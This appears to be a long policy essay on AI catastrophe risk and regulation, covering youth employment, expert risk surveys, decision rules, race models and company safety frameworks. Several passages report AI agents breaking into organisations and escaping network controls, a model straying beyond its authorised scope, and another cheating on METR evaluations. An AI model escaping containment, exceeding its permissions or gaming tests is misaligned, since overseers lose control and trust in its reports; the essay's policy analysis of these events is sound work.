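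Recent graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.7% in June 2026, against 4.1% for all workers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in their unemployment that summer, whether compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. It used June, July and August data from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

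This result and the payroll study's can both be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who gives up on software and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. Fairlie and Wu use a sample designed to represent the country and good comparison groups, so their results are strong evidence against a sudden crisis among graduates. The survey is much less useful for detecting a shift between occupations, because it includes few people of any given age in any given job.

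### Remote work as a rival explanation

Jobs that people can do on a computer at home tend to be ones that a language model can help with. The results of a study that measures only exposure to AI may therefore reflect the effects of remote work. Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners in particular, who learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues and are harder to supervise from a distance.

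*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this with data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. On its own, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. With both in the same model, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence linking graduate unemployment in 2026 to the availability of remote work.

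The timing also counts against blaming AI. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming stresses that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), which uses more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, likewise finds that graduates' searches for exposed jobs had grown longer before the release. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs.

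ChatGPT could have prolonged a decline that began before its release. Young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then fell by about 30 percentage points relative to other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that 13 of those points reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022, and that the other 17 came afterwards. They also find slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could in the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young hires.

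The two groups define a junior worker differently and use different data, and a regression can't easily separate two causes that occur in mostly the same jobs. Forked Lightning suggests that both causes may contribute, because remote work split office jobs into digital pieces that AI could later take over. AI is probably responsible for some of the decline in entry-level hiring, but nobody has shown how much.

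Even the largest estimate falls far short of disempowerment. It concerns an age group that makes up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and total employment is growing. A sustained fall in labour's share of national income would be much better evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But that argument is about systems more capable than today's, so the lack of such a fall by mid-2026 does not refute it.

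### The case for present harms

Some of the fiercest critics of FLI's open letter were people whose work it had cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper published a reply through DAIR (2023), a research institute that Gebru founded. They accused FLI of ignoring harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were flooding the world, and power was concentrating in a few hands. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* adds wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing. Legislators do not need to estimate the probability of these harms, because they are already occurring.

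Bender, Gebru and their colleagues also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the technology sound more capable than it is. Such talk encourages people to trust a chatbot's answers and presents the machine as responsible, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and be accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

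Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more limited objection. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, accepts that misinformation, lost work and safety are all risks, but not in the way FLI implied. According to Techdirt, Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but complained that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms, including security flaws. He and Kapoor have since argued that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as saying that this does not "understate its impact".

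The critics had some reason to accuse FLI of hype, but they were less fair in claiming that it addressed none of the present harms. In its letter, FLI asked about propaganda and jobs and called for watermarks, which the DAIR statement also endorses. The critics also attacked FLI's longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, but a person can reject longtermism and still worry about a disaster in the next ten years.

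The charge of flattery now holds up only partly. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations in 2026, so it is hard to call every warning about capable systems imaginary. But those break-ins support the point about accountability, because writing that "the AI attacked Hugging Face" leaves out OpenAI, which had isolated its test badly.

The two sides are closer on concentrated power than their tone suggests. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Davidson and colleagues worry about the same people, but they ask how far companies' behavior could go, while the critics start from what companies already do.

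### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The charge of distraction is partly a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how much various risks worried them.

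Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Gilardi said that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction pushes out fear of discrimination. But survey participants can report as much worry as they like, while a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings and a research funder has a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi did not test the effect on committees or funders, or the effect of years of headlines. The critics could therefore be right about governments even if they are wrong about the public. To find out,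 somebody would have to check whether hearings and grants on extinction replaced work on present harms or added to it.

### What kind of law this calls for

A safety test before release can show whether a model helps someone hack a network, but not whether thousands of firms will use it instead of training beginners. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that much of the management of gradual risks would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met. Laws that define a catastrophe by the deaths or damage from a single incident would not cover gradual harms.

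Labour law affects them more directly. Legislators could give workers a right to negotiate over how their employer introduces AI, or stop taxing an employee more heavily than software that does the same job. Cash payments would protect people from absolute disempowerment but not from relative disempowerment, because a government that no longer needs its citizens could stop paying them.

Competition law could keep a few companies from controlling the AI systems everyone else relies on. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers, and that developers share their best systems with multiple stakeholders. Sharing systems more widely can conflict with preventing accidents and misuse. Keeping a dangerous model inside two or three well-guarded companies makes it harder for criminals to get, but gives those companies more power.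 Giving courts, legislatures and outside auditors access would be a reasonable compromise, since it spreads power without making the model available to everyone.

Constitutional rules would have to provide the restraint that reluctant soldiers and officials provide now. Davidson and colleagues want principles for how governments use AI, and audits that check AI systems for secret loyalties. A legislature could also reserve certain army and police jobs for people, who can refuse orders, even when machines are cheaper. Workers and citizens will find such protections easier to win early, while employers still need workers and strikes are still a threat.

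## Deciding whether to regulate when the probability is unknown

A legislature that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has to act before one happens, so it can't estimate the probability from past cases. It can ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, or it can use a decision rule that doesn't require a precise estimate.

### What AI researchers estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which gathered predictions from 2,778 researchers. The median answer to this question was 5%. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean was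 18.3%, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

The median estimate doesn't show how much experts disagree. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania gives the 25th and 75th percentiles as 1% and 25% and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

People who cite the survey result also tend to leave out part of the question. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median view as about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). But respondents would also have answered 10% if they saw a 10% chance that people would survive without any power. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher accepts that nobody knows how much of the figure refers to literal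 extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low.

Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned some researchers a narrower question, about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for catastrophe from AI advances of any kind. The narrower event is part of the broader one, so a consistent person could not give it a higher probability.

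The response rate to the AI Impacts survey was 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round. In that round, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but that group is only about 4% of the people invited. If everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was negligible, the survey would be badly misleading.

That is unlikely. AI Impacts described the 2023 survey to researchers only as being about "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. The latest sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on.

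Selection is a much bigger problem with informal samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event on the subject a nearly identical question, and even before the event their median answer was between 40% and 60%. Individual warnings have the same weakness. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He knows the technology far better than most people, but those who think a danger is likely are also more likely to make a career of preventing it.

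### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of catastrophe

Forecasting that AI will become very capable is different from forecasting that it will cause a disaster, and AI Impacts asks about the two separately. Its capability question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, and by 2042 in the latest one. But when AI Impacts asked when every *occupation* could be automated, the answer was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a gap of 56 years makes little sense. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the gap was even wider in 2023, at more than 69 years.

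Forecasts of AI capabilities can be tested. In 2023, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and anyone can check whether it has. A forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be tested in time to be useful.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asks about catastrophe under different assumptions about capability. Its panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the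 best people at mental and physical work. The median expert gave these answers:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Expectations about capability therefore make a fivefold difference to the median risk by 2050.

The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The causes that forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

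A high estimated probability of catastrophe may reflect a low threshold for what counts as one. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an MIT AI Risk Initiative report in which more than 270 experts put the chance of "catastrophic harm" from AI in the next five years at 10% if there are no further safeguards. But their definition included financial losses of more than $100 billion, a threshold below the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

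### Why experts disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, with money for those who succeeded. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, and few participants changed their minds.

The institute then tried again with a smaller group for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate was still about 20% and the sceptics' about 0.1%. The two groups mostly understood each other's arguments and had fairly similar expectations for the next few years. They differed more on how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary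 claim needs. If those differences explain the disagreement, a few more years of benchmark results will not settle it.

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that ignorance of the arguments also plays a part in their disagreement. Only 21% had heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the argument that many different goals lead to power-seeking, and the least worried experts tended to know the least about such concepts. This doesn't show that learning the argument would persuade them, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

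Another disagreement is about how people will respond. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. The median panellist also gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Some forecasters may therefore give a low probability of catastrophe because they expect governments to regulate. An estimate made on that basis is a poor argument against regulating.

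### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton critics of FLI's letter, think governments should ignore these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a probability deserves trust if it is based on past cases or a reliable theory. Insurers use past cases, but AI has never caused an extinction, and the Industrial Revolution or the extinction of animals tells us little about losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers have never observed a large asteroid hitting the Earth, but a reliable theory lets them work out the risk using data on thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable theory of AI, so they think the estimates rest on personal judgment and call them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

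A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never gives a probability below 1%, which exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently which is better, because the exaggeration affects only about 1% of events and lowers the score only slightly each time. A superforecaster who is excellent at predicting elections could therefore be very bad at estimating extinction risk without anyone knowing.

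They also make the political argument that a liberal government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially if the burden falls heavily on one group, such as the developers of open models. On this view, only those who want restrictions have to justify their probability estimates.

The usual reply is that doing nothing also depends on a guess. AI Impacts points out that any decision to rush a technology or regulate it implies a view, stated or not, about the size of its benefits and harms. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that they make such a guess themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could know which way a policy would change it.

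The critics are right that a law should not depend on whether a survey's estimate is 5% or 10%. The estimates show that concern about catastrophe is common among AI researchers, which is a good reason to investigate the risk. But the argument about the burden of proof is much stronger against a ban than against a duty to report accidents, which restricts freedom very little. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a wide range of possible risks, and many regulations could meet that standard.

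### A break-even calculation

Cost-benefit analysis compares what a rule costs with the harm it can be expected to prevent. The comparison can be turned round, so that instead of asking how likely a catastrophe is, a legislator asks how likely it would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. The rule breaks even when

*p* × *r* × *L* = *C*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, *r* is the fraction by which the rule reduces that chance, *L* is the loss and *C* is the yearly cost.

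Suppose a rule costs $50 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. If the catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in losses, the rule saves on average $1 trillion a year times the chance of catastrophe without the rule, so it breaks even when that chance is 5%. These figures are invented, and the table shows how much the break-even chance depends on them.

| Loss | Break-even chance if the rule cuts the risk by a tenth | If it cuts the risk by a hundredth |
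|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Never breaks even | Never breaks even |
| $10 trillion | 5% a year | 50% a year |
| $100 trillion | 0.5% a year | 5% a year |
| $800 trillion | 0.06% a year | 0.6% a year |

The top row shows why the more probable disasters are not enough to justify the rule. Even if AI were certain to cause $100 billion of damage every year, preventing a tenth of it would save only $10 billion, less than the rule's $50 billion cost. A rule this expensive is worth having only if it prevents something much worse.

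The bottom row roughly fits the catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The deaths of 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, would be an $800 trillion loss at $1 million each, which is far below the value US agencies put on an American life. The median expert gives the catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. That is about 0.2% a year, well above the break-even point of 0.06%. If progress is slow, the chance is about 0.04% a year, slightly below break-even. On these assumptions, whether the rule is worthwhile depends mainly on how quickly AI improves, and there is some hope of checking experts' forecasts of that.

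The calculation assumes that someone can put a money value on the loss and that society cares only about average outcomes. It also needs a value for *r*, which none of the surveys measure. A rule that made companies fill in forms without making their systems safer would have an *r* of zero, so it would not be justified however likely a catastrophe was.

Without a realistic estimate of *r*, very large potential losses can justify almost anything. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) discusses the argument that more mathematical work on AI safety is worthwhile because cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is correct, but by the same reasoning a cut of one in a billion would save about eight lives, enough to justify a small grant to almost any project whose supporters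 claim it might help. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

### Rules for unknown probabilities

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised the ordinary precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a danger even without proof. Regulations create dangers too. A rule that delays a medical AI system might prevent some deaths and cause others, so a principle that forbids every unproven risk forbids both the system and the rule.

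In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), Sunstein defends a narrower version of the precautionary principle. He argues that when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability, it can make sense to choose the policy with the least bad worst case, a rule known as maximin. Because maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, he adds that the policy must not cost too much or create a catastrophic risk of its own.

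People dispute whether AI regulation meets the second condition. Yann LeCun thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown, and TVW quotes him saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". If strict licensing left two companies in control of everything people read, regulating would also have a terrible worst case, and maximin would no longer clearly favour it. The principle gives much stronger support to safeguards that don't concentrate power, such as secure testing, than to rules only the largest companies could satisfy.

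The economist Martin Weitzman reached a more radical conclusion in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His argument concerns probability distributions with "fat tails", in which extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, and each tenfold larger loss is ten times less likely. Each of these losses adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as larger losses are included. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely, the total would never exceed about $11 billion.

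Weitzman showed that limited data can produce a fat-tailed probability distribution, because people who are unsure how widely outcomes vary have to allow for very extreme ones. He also assumed that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people get closer to having nothing. Together these assumptions make the expected loss infinite, so the result of any cost-benefit analysis depends on where the analyst caps the loss.

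William Nordhaus and other economists objected that no society would give up everything it has to avoid a tiny risk, and that a reasonable cap makes the infinity disappear. Pandemics and nuclear war may have fat tails as well, and a country cannot spend its whole income on each of them. The problem is harder for AI because nobody has data on the shape of the tail. Weitzman's argument is a good reason to include the worst outcomes in the analysis, but a legislature can't use it to decide how much to spend.

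Minimax regret is a less extreme decision rule. It chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best alternative. Suppose again that regulation costs $50 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If the true chance of catastrophe is zero, a government that regulated regrets the $50 billion a year it spent. If the true chance is 2% a year, regulation would have saved $200 billion, so a government that did nothing regrets losing the net gain of $150 billion. Doing nothing has the larger possible regret, so minimax regret favours regulation. The two regrets are equal when the highest plausible chance is 1%, twice the ordinary break-even point. Legislators using this method therefore need to agree only on the highest plausible probability, but sceptics and worriers will disagree about that too.

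Sometimes a decision depends less on the probability of catastrophe than people expect. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models whether a company should take computing power for extra safety research from its customers or from its work on more capable systems. The answer is the same whether Gan assumes a 75% or a 25% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. These probabilities are scenarios, not forecasts, but two people who disagree about the danger could still agree on where the computing power should come from.

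### Slow adoption while learning

These rules all treat regulation as a one-time choice, though governments can wait, learn and change their minds. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu, who signed FLI's letter, and Todd Lensman work out how quickly a society should adopt a technology that makes it richer but might turn out to be dangerous.

In one model of technology adoption, nobody knows at first whether a disaster is possible. Each year without one makes people more confident that the technology is safe. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one, so the damage is greater if more have switched. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. Companies would adopt it too quickly on their own because they don't bear all of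 the damage.

A more productive technology can justify slower adoption if the damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity, as it might if a more capable AI system could also do more harm. Waiting then avoids a bigger loss while people learn about the risk. If damage doesn't grow with productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

The conclusion depends heavily on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn as time passes. In work by the economist Joshua Gans, people learn by using the technology, which he notes generally favours faster adoption. People learn about AI in both ways. OpenAI and Anthropic learned a lot in 2026 from break-ins that happened during tests, before any wider release, but no test will show what happens when a million companies use the same model. Starting with limited use and expanding it in stages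 would teach people some of this without exposing every industry at once.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) presents an alternative to regulating AI as a catastrophic hazard. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people and institutions in control.

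They first claim that AI will spread slowly. People have to invent a method, build useful products with it, get others to use them and reorganise work around them. These stages are separate, and the later ones take longest. Factories needed about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because they had to be redesigned around it. In fields such as medicine, safety rules and the risk of serious harm from mistakes slow adoption further. Consistent with this, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI greatly increased coding but had a much smaller effect on software releases.

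Narayanan and Kapoor treat control as an engineering problem that people already know a good deal about. Companies can give a system only the access it needs, monitor it, and build in circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. None of these measures requires the system to have perfect goals. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, much as machine operators replaced people who lifted things by hand. They also doubt that intelligence alone gives a system power over the world, and they predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

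They want governments to put resilience before restriction. They oppose nonproliferation, policies that limit who can have powerful AI, because the technology gets cheaper every year and such policies would make a few protected companies single points of failure. They would put defences closer to the harm, for example by filtering phishing emails instead of trying to stop every model from writing them. They also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research that reduces uncertainty.

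Narayanan and Kapoor have since mostly clarified their argument rather than retreated from it. Their September 2025 guide to the essay stressed that the number of people who open a chatbot is a poor measure of how far AI has changed their work. Later that year they wrote a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon escapes human control. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds a system that can do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be more open about what they are building.

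Scott Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2027*, had already replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that workers use AI without waiting for their employers to reorganise. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that AI could still diffuse slowly even if workers do this.

The more serious problem is that some dangers do not depend on customers adopting AI, so slow adoption would not delay them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and AI systems that speed up AI research would do most of that work inside a few companies before hospitals or factories had bought anything. The agents at OpenAI had also escaped the kind of ordinary engineering safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although OpenAI had implemented them badly and could do better.

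Their prediction about persuasion also looks less reliable now. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI increased charitable gifts about three times as much as professional canvassers did. This doesn't refute the prediction, because giving a few pence to charity is hardly against the donor's interests.

Resilience is a good investment whichever side is right, because stronger hospitals, power grids and software also protect people against human attackers and accidents. It is less adequate as the whole policy, because some harms, such as a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, spread faster than people can recover from them. Controlling the source of those harms is worthwhile even if the control is imperfect.

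### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem of when to regulate an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on weak evidence, their rules may be useless or unnecessary, and hard to remove. For example, a government acting in March 2023 might have focused on limiting chatbots, but the more serious incidents of 2026 involved agents. If governments wait for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened, or the systems may be too widespread to control.

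Early rules are easier to defend if they are cheap and produce information, as rules requiring incident reports and independent tests do. A legislature can also give a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless new evidence supports it. Or it can make stricter duties take effect once a model shows a particular ability. The government then does not have to predict when the ability will arrive, but someone has to measure it reliably. That can be difficult, as when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not produce a robust time horizon for it.

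A government that waited for an actual disaster would have a clearer and probably more persuasive trigger for regulation, but if AI advances rapidly, it would quite likely be writing its rules several years after the systems it was worried about had arrived. In the rapid scenario used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, AI matches the best people at nearly everything by 2030. Yet assuming that an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happens by 2050, the panel gave only a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, and even odds that it would come by 2035.

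## Company incentives, voluntary commitments and liability

A company that releases a risky AI model keeps most of the profit if all goes well and pays for only part of the damage if it does not. Suppose three more months of testing would cost a company $5 billion in sales and prevent $8 billion of expected damage to other people. Society would be $3 billion better off if the company waited. But if the company expects to pay for only a quarter of the damage, waiting saves it $2 billion and costs it $5 billion. Its managers may release the model without the extra testing even if they are careful people who believe the warnings.

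Competition gives a company more to lose by waiting, because a rival may use the three months to take the company's customers or technical lead. Waiting also seems pointless if the rival will soon release a similar model anyway.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

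A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is. If both are completely safe, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, and winning is worth 1. The cut costs it only half a point, because the added danger matters to it only if it wins, which happens half the time. So it cuts, and the other team does the same. They stop at *s* = 0.5, where winning is worth only half as much and another cut would gain and lose the same amount. In general, the teams settle at

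*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows its own capability and where all teams know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
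| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and so does a higher *μ*, which means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Having fewer teams usually reduces the risk too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are in the race.

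More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capability. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. AI companies publish their test scores, so they are probably closer to this case than to ignorance. Secrecy would be an awkward remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

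Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also has a single prize, while real companies sell competing products for years and can lose customers by selling a dangerous one. Its prediction is most plausible if a small lead could become permanent, as it might if AI systems took over AI research.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Most leading developers have published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether a company states how much risk it will accept, whether it looks for dangers not yet identified, and whether anyone independent checks its decisions.

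Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practices found among the twelve.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
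| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

Comparing companies with the peer ceiling largely avoids the objection that it may be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power, because the ceiling includes only promises that another AI company had already made. The gap is widest in governance, where improvement requires no scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

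All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have broken a promise. However, Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The scores also involve judgment, and several companies have since changed their policies.

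Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped this promise in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while a careless one carries on, the careless one may win. But the change makes Anthropic's caution depend on its lead, much as the leader's does in the race model, so the pledge is now weakest when the race is closest. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that measure their risk against their competitors' could weaken their standards together.

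Nothing outside Anthropic stopped it from rewriting its own policy. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but a company may avoid the fine by amending a promise before breaking it. A $1 million fine is also only a millionth of the value of a company worth $1 trillion.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's behaviour after its agents broke into Hugging Face is better evidence of restraint. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning needed to prepare its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after another agent got past its network controls, it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved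 the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions count against the bleakest version of the race model, in which no leading company would stop by itself. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had escaped, and it decided what to pause and when to resume. It promised to restart training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no one else the power to check them. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the report that it had shelved the earlier version. That may have been long enough to fix the fault, but if it wasn't, outsiders could not have made OpenAI wait longer.

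OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve the model. Business customers do not want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, so the model was a defective product as well as a hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that markets already give companies a reason to prevent accidents with their products but do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. A model that did exactly what its customers wanted and was also very good at designing viruses would be a harder test of OpenAI's restraint.

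### Calls to slow down together

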